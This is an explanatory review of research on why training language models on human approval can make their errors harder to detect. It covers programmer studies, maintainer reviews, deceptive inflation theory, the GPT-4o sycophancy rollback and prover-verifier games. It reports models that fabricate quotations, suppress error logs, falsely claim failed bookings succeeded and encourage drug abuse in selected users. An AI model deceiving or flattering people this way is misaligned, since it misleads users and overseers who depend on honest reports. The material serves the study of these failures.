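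*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. In a session of 45 to 60 minutes, each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion about its output generated by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Participants assumed that the function was correct and decided whether the assertion described it correctly. The researchers used one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of 26 functions and balanced the two, so about half of the assertions participants saw were wrong.

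Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. They accepted the other 51% of incorrect assertions, a false positive rate similar to that of the students who judged whole programs from an RLHF-trained model in the study by Wen and colleagues. Participants accepted about 62% of all the assertions, although only half were right. At these rates, 41% of the assertions they accepted would be wrong.

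The programmers' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 5, stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether or not they had judged it correctly. A supervisor could not have used their confidence to decide which approvals to check again.

The averages conceal large differences between functions. Kaufman and colleagues later chose five functions for a closer look, three with the biggest gap between the two kinds of assertion and two with the smallest:

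| Function | What it should do | Rejected the wrong assertion | Accepted the right assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common` | List the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats | 10% | 92% |
| `match_parens` | Check whether two strings of brackets can be joined into a balanced one | 82% | 18% |
| `has_close_elements` | Check whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold | 18% | 77% |
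| `any_int` | Check whether three numbers are all whole and one is the sum of the others | 75% | 82% |
| `choose_num` | Find the largest even number in a range | 60% | 61% |

About 720 judgments were spread over 52 assertions, so each of these percentages comes from only about 14 people on average. Still, the `common` case shows how a wrong assertion can get past almost everyone. The assertion compared the function's output with a sorted list of the elements of the first list that also appear in the second. That sorted list keeps repeats, which is easy to overlook. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion compares this with [1, 1] and stops the program.

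For `match_parens`, participants made the opposite error, rejecting most of the correct assertions. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be biased towards accepting AI suggestions, and that recognizing a logical statement as wrong may take more mental effort than confirming it is right. All the assertions came from AI models, so the experiment cannot show whether participants would have judged human-written ones differently.

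#### Explanations, time and experience

Some assertions came with a comment in plain English. The researchers prepared four comments for each assertion: one that matched it exactly, one that was stricter, one that left something out and one that was wrong in both directions. They had preregistered a prediction that comments would help.

Comments gave no overall benefit. People spent longer on an assertion with an exact comment (114.5 seconds, against 94.3 without a comment) but did not judge it significantly more accurately. Comments that left something out seem to have lowered accuracy. Participants judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with these comments, compared with 62.7% with no comment. That difference is only suggestive, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments (p = 0.037). This result is close to the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers did not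 correct for the number of tests they ran, so it needs replication. Participants were also more confident with incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). The lack of benefit fits the earlier finding that lay readers' trust in AI answers rose with the length of the explanation, while their ability to tell right from wrong did not.

Participants who rejected a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted one spent 97 seconds. For correct assertions, time made almost no difference. The researchers did not assign the times, so it is unclear whether slower reading helped people find the error or people who sensed an error spent longer investigating.

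Interviews with ten more programmers, who thought aloud while judging five assertions each, give some support to the second explanation. In 18 of the 29 cases where they considered an assertion wrong, they worked through an example on which it failed. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected the assertion was wrong and used the example to confirm it. The suspicion usually came from comparing the assertion with the description clause by clause or from tracing its logic. Such a reader has little reason to look for a counterexample when an assertion mentions everything in the description, as the wrong one for `common` seems to. Clause-by-clause comparison works better when the error is an omission. For example, one programmer quickly noticed that a wrong assertion for `any_int` did not require the numbers to be integers.

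Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill, practice with assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. General experience did not reliably help in the 2013 experiment either. Braz and colleagues found that detection of the vulnerability varied with how often people reviewed code. Practice at reviewing, or knowledge of a particular kind of bug, may help more than years of programming.

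Programmers may not accept wrong AI-written assertions at a rate of 51% in their daily work. The researchers removed trivial assertions and those with only syntax errors, so the remaining wrong ones were plausible. They had also designed the experiment to test comments, and noticed the large gap between right and wrong assertions only in early analysis. The assertions came from models that are now several generations old. Newer models presumably write fewer wrong ones, but the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining errors would be easier or harder for people to see.

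### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Human review looks much better when compared with automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review AI-written contributions. Maintainers look after an open-source project and decide which changes to merge into its official code. These four worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. All three projects are widely used by Python programmers and feature in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that developers use to test their AI systems. An AI system passes a problem if its change passes the project's tests.

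Maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written contributions as if deciding whether to merge them. They would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests. According to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*, the rejected share ranged from half to two thirds depending on the model.

These reviewers knew the projects well, unlike OpenAI's contractors, and McAleese and colleagues had named missing knowledge as a cause of missed bugs. But the two studies measured different things. The maintainers had to give a main reason for each rejection: the change did not do its job, it broke other code, or the code quality was poor. Working code that is hard to read or ignores a project's conventions would fall under the last reason, so some of the rejections had nothing to do with bugs. The study shows that maintainers object to many changes that pass tests, but it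 had no independent list of the faults in each contribution, so it can't show how many bugs the maintainers also missed.

METR checked how consistent the maintainers' standards were by giving them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have accepted 68% of them. METR treats the disagreement as noise in the decisions, but some of it may have other causes. For example, a project's standards may have risen since the original decision, or the first reviewer may have missed a problem that the second one saw.

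To allow for this, METR reports a model's acceptance rate as a percentage of the 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, the model would score 50%. The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones, which may not hold if they recognise the AI's style and read it more suspiciously. It also rests on only 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be between about 54% and 80%, which would put the same model's score between about 63% and 43%.

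## Why would training on human approval make errors harder to see?

Developers train models on evaluators' ratings, so if evaluators regularly overlook a certain kind of error, training can make a model produce more of it.

### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards, or ways of scoring the same output. The oracle reward measures what developers want, such as whether a program works or an answer is true. Determining it can take several experts with no time limit, so it is usually too expensive to use in training. The human reward is the score an individual evaluator gives, often within minutes. The proxy reward is an automatic score that replaces the human reward during training.

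The human reward differs from the oracle reward wherever people miss errors. The proxy reward imitates the human reward, so it reproduces those mistakes and adds inaccuracies of its own. Training then pushes the model towards a high proxy reward, whether or not the oracle reward also rises.

In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a program earned the proxy reward by passing the two simplest tests for its problem. The proxy's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The full test suite's correlation with the verdicts was only 0.49, so the verdicts matched the proxy more closely than they matched actual correctness. A developer who judged this proxy only by how well it predicted evaluators' verdicts would have seen little reason for concern.

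A model can also exploit a proxy in ways that people easily notice. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising system trained on an automatic score called ROUGE. The system learned to write barely readable summaries that scored well. The outcome is worse if the proxy has the same weakness as people, because the evaluators who later check the model will fall for the same trick. The model never sees those evaluators' scores during training, so it can mislead them only if what it learned from the proxy also works on people. That is harder than exploiting a crude formula, but Wen and colleagues found that it happened.

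### The visible errors go first

Suppose developers train a model on a programming puzzle that it cannot solve. All its programs are wrong, but in different ways. Some crash when the input is an empty list, which raters tend to try early. Others give wrong results only for very large numbers, which raters seldom try. A proxy that imitates the raters scores the programs that crash lower than the others. Training therefore makes the crashes rarer and the errors on large numbers more common, even though the model is no better at solving the puzzle.

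In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators often started by looking for boundary errors, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. After RLHF, the model made fewer of these errors. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made faults harder to find by reading. The evaluators fell back on writing their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

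A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how strong the effect can be. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, perfect training would give each answer *y* the new probability

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *r* is the proxy reward and β is the size of the penalty. A smaller β lets training change the model more. Suppose that 80% of the model's answers to some problems contain an obvious error, the other 20% contain a buried one, and none are correct. Raters approve 20% of the answers with an obvious error and 70% of those with a buried one. For simplicity, the proxy reward is equal to the approval rate.

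| Stage | Obvious error | Buried error | Approved by raters | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| After training, β = 0.25 | 35% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| After training, β = 0.125 | 7% | 93% | 67% | 0% |

Approval more than doubles while correctness stays at zero. A developer who looked only at approval would see steady progress.

Training on approval can be useful if the model sometimes solves the problems. Suppose half its answers are correct, 40% contain an obvious error and 10% a buried one, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers. With β at 0.25, training raises the share of correct answers to 88% and lowers the share of wrong answers among the approved ones from 25% to about 7%. But raters now accept 52% of the remaining wrong answers instead of 30%, the same increase as on the unsolvable problems. This is because the formula shifts the balance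 between obvious and buried errors by the same factor however many correct answers there are.

Whether training on approval does more good than harm therefore depends on how easily a model can earn approval by being right. It can do so on tasks within its ability, but on harder tasks, looking right may be its main way to gain approval. The formula simplifies real training, where a reward model's scores come from comparisons and the algorithm only approximates the ideal solution.

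Wen and colleagues also trained a model on the oracle reward with the same method, as a control. The model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the proxy caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Raters often disagree, and some of their ratings are slips, but the slips largely cancel out. Suppose that 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B. If every rater clicks the wrong button one time in five, the share that appears to prefer A falls to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The reward model still learns to score A higher, although the gap between the scores shrinks from about 1.4 to 0.75. More ratings make the estimate more reliable.

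If a rater sees everything and chooses between two outputs with the probabilities given by the earlier formula for reward models, the true value of every output can be worked out from unlimited comparisons, up to a constant that does not affect which is best. This result comes from Skalse and colleagues, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from it.

Mistakes that raters share don't cancel out. Suppose one of two answers contains an invented statistic that makes it look well researched, and 68% of raters prefer it for that reason. Ten times as many ratings would give a more precise estimate of the same wrong preference. The reward model would predict the raters' choices well, including this mistake.

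*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes this argument formally for raters' preference for agreement. It assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which rules out errors in the reward model as the cause, and finds that training still amplifies the preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses similar reasoning and argues that, to a first approximation, training makes a model more agreeable if the starting model's answers that endorse the user's view have a higher learned reward on average than its other answers. Even a small average difference is enough, so the modest taste for validation in preference data could matter. Both papers describe an idealised mechanism, and the size of the effect in a commercial model would also depend on how hard developers optimise and what other rewards they use.

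Random error can still do some harm in practice, because reward models learn from limited data and training pushes the AI toward answers that they overrate. In 2017, a DeepMind project trained agents to play video games from human feedback. When the feedback stopped early, the reward model sometimes overestimated the value of situations that no person had rated. One agent learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning or losing the point. Anyone watching could see that this was wrong, and more feedback could have corrected it, but more feedback can't correct a mistake that the raters themselves keep making.

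### The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

The same project produced an early example of a mistake that raters could hardly avoid. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or game and chose the clip closer to the goal. The system worked out the reward function that best explained these choices and trained on it. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

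Another robot was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the evaluator, who saw a flat picture from one angle.

Some of the robot's movements happened to look like a grasp, the evaluator preferred them, and training made them more frequent. This could happen without the robot knowing that a camera or a person existed. Additional evaluators watching the same clips would probably have made the same choice. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

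### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues generalized the robot hand problem into a theory. In their model, an AI agent carries out a task and a rater sees only part of what happened, such as a log file. Several histories can produce the same log, so the rater has to guess which one occurred.

The theory assumes a sensible rater whose only handicap is missing information. After reading a log, this rater assigns a probability to each history that could have produced it, and values the log at the average value of those histories, weighted by probability. Given two logs, the rater usually prefers the one with the higher value, with an ordinary amount of random noise. Lang and colleagues expect real raters to do at least as badly.

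Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything. It therefore learns the apparent value of the agent's behaviour instead of its true value. Averaged over everything an agent does under a policy π (its way of behaving), the two are related as follows:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi)$$

*J* is the true value and *J*<sub>obs</sub> the apparent value. *E*⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the agent, and *E*⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it.

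Suppose RLHF selects a policy other than the truly best one. The selected policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value. By the equation, this is possible only if the rater overestimates it more than the best policy, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues, who prove this result, call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation", because the agent makes its results look better than they are. They call the decrease in underestimation "overjustification", because the agent gives up some true value to keep the rater from underestimating it.

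#### Hidden errors and needless detail

In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without the command. If it fails, the log shows an error unless the agent added the command, in which case the log is empty. A rater who sees an empty log cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

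As a hypothetical example, suppose a rater values a skipped installation at 0, a failed one with a visible error at −5, and a failed one with a hidden error at −6. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure, the silent log appears to be worth 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6. After a failure, hiding the error therefore raises the apparent value by 4.4 points while lowering the true value by 1. Showing the error gets a higher rating only if the rater believes that more than 83% of silent logs hide a failure.

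A more suspicious rater creates the opposite problem by leading the agent to show too much. In another example, the log reports an installation only if it fails, so a log that doesn't mention one could mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. If the rater suspects the agent never tried, the agent gets a higher rating by turning on detailed logging, which proves that it did the work but gives the rater a lot of text they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

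Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on both examples. In the first, the agents switched between hiding errors and normal logging exactly where the theory predicted, and in the second the predictions were right in all but four cases. They also tried a version of RLHF that accounts for what the rater could see and believe. It found the best policy in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. To use this method, developers need to know the rater's beliefs, which they don't know for real people. In some tasks, even knowing those beliefs is not enough, because the rater's choices are compatible with very different preferences.

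#### When the theory does not apply

The theorem does not predict a failure in every case. There is no problem if the rater sees everything. The problem also disappears if the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly, since this rater could estimate the agent's average performance without looking at any log. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. In some tasks the policy that looks best is the best, and the theorem then predicts no failure. The proof also assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that all ratings come from one person with fixed values. It does not show how large either failure will be.

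The theory fits people who judge AI answers only loosely, because they may have the whole text in front of them. An evaluator with three minutes for a long passage has in effect seen only part of it. But a programmer who reads `[[]] * n` without noticing that it repeats the same list has seen the bug and failed to understand it. The theory does not directly cover that case, although the effect on the ratings may be similar. The theory best fits an agent that searches the web or runs programs out of the user's sight and then reports back.

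### Training on users' clicks

The best-documented commercial case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI says it released the update on 24 and 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

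The update added a reward based on users' clicks, made better use of the model's memory of each user, and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous". It later added that memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

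The checks before release missed the update's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Trial users approved of the update, as one would expect if it had made the model better at pleasing them. Some specialists were uneasy, but none had explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

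This case supports part of the argument. After OpenAI introduced a reward based on users' approval, along with other changes, users approved of the resulting model but OpenAI considered it worse. But the explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that tested the changes separately. The fault was flattery, so the case does not show that factual errors became harder to see. The flattery was also easy to see once enough people used the model, perhaps because it is more obvious across many conversations than in one pleasant reply.

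#### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied where training on clicks might lead if nobody intervened. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, they collected conversations that the simulated users liked or disliked and trained on them.

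In one task, the chatbot had to make a booking for the user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned it. During training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead cast doubt on the trip or carried on as though it had never tried to book. This is deceptive inflation in a setting similar to the log-file setting described by Lang and colleagues.

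Another task simulated therapy-like conversations in which users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse. When Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users reward such encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their character descriptions and encourage them, while behaving properly with the other 98%. It scored about the same on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity as before training, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

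Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the behaviour by using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Like raters who notice only obvious errors, the filter removed the lie it could detect and left a subtler way to avoid bad feedback. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did not help much either. In the therapy conversations, it improved the model's scores on the public tests without making the model less harmful.

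Williams and colleagues found similar results with several of Google's Gemma 2 models. These experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so with real users. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that some settings are unrealistic. They considered repeated training on real people too costly and, for these topics, potentially unethical.

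### Why users' feedback is easier to exploit than annotators'

Paid annotators can make all the errors already described, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's conversation contains much more information, including opinions, worries and sometimes a stored history, so a model trained on users' approval can learn different tricks for different people. In some training set-ups, annotators also reveal such information because they talk to the model themselves before rating it.

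Users also click for different reasons than annotators do. Developers can instruct annotators, test them and pay them to look for errors. A user may click a thumbs-up simply because the answer pleased them, and may do so before discovering that the advice was bad. However, users' clicks cost developers almost nothing, and they show what people want from a product in situations that annotators may never see. Williams and colleagues expect annotators to be strictly harder for a model to exploit than users, so they treat results with paid evaluators, such as those of Wen and colleagues, as a conservative estimate of what training on users would do. That is plausible, but neither study compared the two groups on the same task.

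### What automated checks change

In mathematics and programming, developers now often train models directly on results that a program can check. This removes the incentive to look right to a person, because a confident explanation with a wrong final number gets no reward, and neither does a neat program that fails its tests.

How much an automatic check helps depends on what it covers. The proxy that Wen and colleagues used for programming was automatic, and it failed because it ran only two easy tests for each problem. A full test suite is better, but it can still reward a program that breaks something the tests do not cover. Tests can also leave out whether other programmers can read the code, and METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. No reliable automatic check exists for many questions, such as whether a legal argument or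 a piece of medical advice is sound.

Checking only the final answer, even perfectly, does not reward a model for making its working easy to check. In the OpenAI study *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school-level maths problems and rewarded it only for getting the answer right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training most of the text was unintelligible.

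The researchers then recruited 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model, and the study collected almost 16,000 judgments. The contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they came from the model before this training. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model, especially on problems that it often got wrong. According to OpenAI's summary, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions.

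This doesn't necessarily contradict Wen and colleagues' finding that training on the oracle reward misled people far less. They compared a model trained for correctness with one trained on a flawed proxy, while Kirchner and colleagues compared a model trained for correctness with an earlier version of itself. Wen and colleagues also measured how often people believed wrong outputs, whereas the contractors' errors could include rejecting a correct solution that they couldn't follow. Training for correctness seems to remove the pressure to be persuasive but does nothing to keep the text readable.

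### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues tried to restore readability with a "prover-verifier game". The prover is the model that writes solutions. The verifier is a much smaller model, built with about a thousandth of the computing power in the main experiment, that estimates whether a solution is correct. Each round has two stages:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, including some from provers in earlier rounds.
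2. They train the prover in two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns one for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

The sneaky role produces the kind of error that ordinary RLHF might produce by accident, and the next verifier learns from it. In an early round, one wrong solution discussed the meaning of "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. A later one calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. It set out every step clearly but gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it included four gallons of paint in the cost instead of three.

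As the rounds went on, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved many more problems correctly. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The contractors' improvement surprised them because they had trained the prover to convince a small model, without using any human ratings.

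The evidence about the sneaky solutions is weaker. Contractors seemed to find them harder to spot in later rounds, but this was a pilot study with only ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The pilot also tested a version, close to ordinary RLHF, in which the prover had no roles and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. That version did not make solutions significantly easier for people to judge.

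The size of the verifier also seemed to matter. A verifier ten times smaller than the main one made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier cannot follow the solutions at all, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

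The method has limits that matter for harder work. It needs problems with known answers, and it was tested on only one set of fairly easy problems with quite standard solutions. The contractors had 45 seconds, so it is unclear whether the training would help someone with an hour. The same model learns to write both checkable solutions and convincing wrong ones, so it can produce either on request.

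*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) follows up a suggestion by Kirchner and colleagues by training one model only to solve problems and a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The solver's accuracy should not suffer, because the translator does not change how the solver works. In the experiments, training was stable and solutions became more readable with no loss of accuracy, but readability was judged qualitatively. The paper leaves tests with people to future work, so the original 45-second experiment is still the main evidence here that training for checkability helps human evaluators.

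## Did RLHF make models more convincing without making them more correct?

Wen and colleagues trained two small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. People approved more of the later outputs and accepted far more of the wrong ones, although the models had become hardly any more accurate. In December 2025, three other researchers reported that the question-answering model and its automatic grader had lacked information they needed during the training. Accuracy rose when the researchers supplied that information and switched to a newer model.

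### Two tasks and three rewards

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The original questions have four options, and Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. They started with Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it to imitate 531 answers with arguments from an earlier study.

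In the programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to APPS puzzles. The researchers started from DeepSeek-Coder 7B and trained it to imitate the benchmark's reference solutions. They then compared these two starting models with their RLHF-trained versions.

For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models separately. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 examples in which people with no time limit had judged an answer to this kind of question and the argument for it. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers to their prompt and pick the better one. Companies use the site's ratings to evaluate and advertise their models, so it seemed a realistic source of human preferences.

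For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting model passed.

None of these rewards was meant to make the model mislead anyone. In earlier experiments, researchers had told models to deceive people or trained them to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether misleading outputs would emerge from "standard, innocuous practices". Much of the later dispute is about whether the practices they used were standard.

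### The evaluators' working conditions

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork, a website for freelancers, to judge arguments. After giving each person ten practice items, they kept 35 of the people, removing those who made too many mistakes and especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They also hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students, to judge programs, and kept 10. They dropped the careless ones and those who seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's verdicts as their own. The evaluators they kept were probably better than the pool they came from.

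People judging an argument had three minutes and could see the whole passage. Reading a 5,000-token passage once at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, so they had to search it for the relevant parts. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The website blocked copying to keep them from pasting the code into ChatGPT.

A correct verdict on an argument paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. For programs, the pay also depended on how confident the student claimed to be:

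| Stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay if the chance of being right is *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | 1 + 8*p* |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | 2 + 2*p* |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | 2 |

Claiming 100% confidence paid best on average whenever a student's verdict had more than a one-in-six chance of being right. The more likely of the two verdicts always has at least a one-in-two chance, so a student who cared only about money would always have claimed to be certain. The researchers had deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence figures as probabilities. But the scheme paid the same for approving a program as for rejecting it, so it gave students no reason to accept more wrong programs after RLHF than before.

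For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and collected verdicts on both models' outputs. Evaluators did not know which model had written an output, and none saw the same question twice. Both models were right on 100 of the questions, both were wrong on another 100, and only one was right on the remaining 50. The researchers then reweighted the verdicts to reflect how often each case occurs naturally.

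They calculated false positive rates only on questions that both models got wrong. The question-answering task has two options, so both models had defended the same wrong one, and any difference in approval must come from their arguments.

### What changed after RLHF

Approval, overall error and false positives all rose with each of the three rewards:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
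|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely moved. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4.

An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options is worse than random guessing, which would average 50%. The rule that counted "unsure" as a rejection cannot explain this, because about half of the model's answers were correct, so someone who chose "unsure" every time would have been wrong only about 50% of the time. In 250 random guesses, an error rate this far from 50% would occur less than one time in a hundred, although the reweighting makes the real uncertainty somewhat larger.

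After training with the task-specific reward model, the arguments seem to have made it harder for evaluators to tell correct answers from wrong ones. If about half of the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in the acceptance of wrong answers should have raised total approval by about 12 points, but approval rose by only 6. This suggests that evaluators also accepted fewer correct answers than before, which greater trust alone would not explain. The estimate is rough because the false positive rate covers only some of the wrong answers.

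Most evaluators made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible people could not have produced these results. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one, and nine out of ten among the students judging programs. Wen and colleagues tested whether the average evaluator's error rate had risen and found p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05, as one might expect with ten people.

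After a model was trained with RLHF, evaluators were more often fully confident that its wrong arguments were correct. Students also called its wrong programs correct more often, but the increase was mainly in judgments made with 75% confidence. The researchers suspect that the students knew the puzzles were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### How wrong arguments won people over

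Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question was about a story in which a doctor examines Parks, an alien, without becoming suspicious. The correct answer was that Parks's species has nearly the same anatomy as humans. Both models answered instead that his disguise was too good, and both supported this with a quotation in which the doctor praises his healthy human body. Wen and colleagues class these quotations as fabricated. The starting model's quotation ended in a garbled clause, and the evaluator rejected the argument. The trained model fit its quotation smoothly into its account, and the evaluator accepted the argument, citing the doctor's words as proof.

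Sometimes the trained model cited genuine evidence selectively. Another question asked whether the Belphins, the rulers of Earth in a science fiction story, were robots or aliens. They were robots, but the model argued that they were aliens by quoting a line in which they say they come from beyond the stars, and the evaluator found the argument accurate.

The trained model also contradicted itself less. In one case, the starting model argued for its own answer and then for the other one, so the evaluator chose "unsure". The trained model argued for only one answer, and the evaluator agreed with it.

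Some of the faults were in the reasoning. One question asked how "hybrid" journals, which make only some of their articles free to read, differ from journals that make all of them free. The trained model argued that hybrid journals use "green" open access because their authors can pay to make an article free. Being able to pay does not make the access "green", a term with a specific meaning that the model never gave. The evaluator wrote that the missing definitions would be needed for complete certainty, but still approved the answer with 75% confidence.

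### How wrong programs passed

The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, whereas the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. In one puzzle about sums in a list, the trained model's program used nested loops and no helper functions, and this tangled logic made students rely on their tests. The starting model had put its logic into a single function, where students could easily see the mistake. Students approved the trained model's program after it passed their tests, although it passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

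In another puzzle, about a ticket clerk who has to give change, the starting model's program compared each customer's banknote with `b[i-1]` and `b[i-2]`, the previous two customers' notes. Students rejected it because they expected those expressions to cause a crash for the first customers in the queue. Python would not crash there. It reads an index of −1 as the last item in the list, so the program would compare the first customer's note with the last customer's. If Wen and colleagues describe their reasoning correctly, the students were right to reject the program, but for the wrong reason. The trained model's program checked that an earlier customer existed before looking two places back, and it passed all five tests its evaluator wrote.

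#### The program that passed only 26.8% of its tests

A student marked another program, which also scored 26.8%, as certainly correct after it passed four tests. The puzzle is *Text Document Analysis*, from the programming competition website Codeforces. The input is a line of letters, underscores and brackets. A word is an unbroken run of letters. The program has to print the length of the longest word outside brackets and the number of words inside them.

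The trained model's program reads the line one character at a time and tracks the length of the current word. At an underscore, it compares that length with the longest so far. At a bracket of either kind, it adds one to its count of bracketed words if a word has just ended. In both cases, it then resets the length to zero.

The program wrongly treats a word directly before an opening bracket as inside the brackets, so it never measures that word. Inside brackets, it fails to count a word followed by an underscore, and may record that word's length as the length of the longest outside word. It also never measures a word at the end of the line.

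Working through a few inputs by hand shows how easily these faults escape notice:

| Input | Correct output | The program's output |
|---|---|---|
| `_Hello_(and)` | 5 1 | 5 1 |
| `_Hello_Vasya(and_Petya)` | 5 2 | 5 2 |
| `_Hello_Vasya(and_Petya)__bye_(and_OK)` | 5 4 | 5 3 |
| `(and_OK)` | 0 2 | 3 1 |
| `Hello` | 5 0 | 0 0 |

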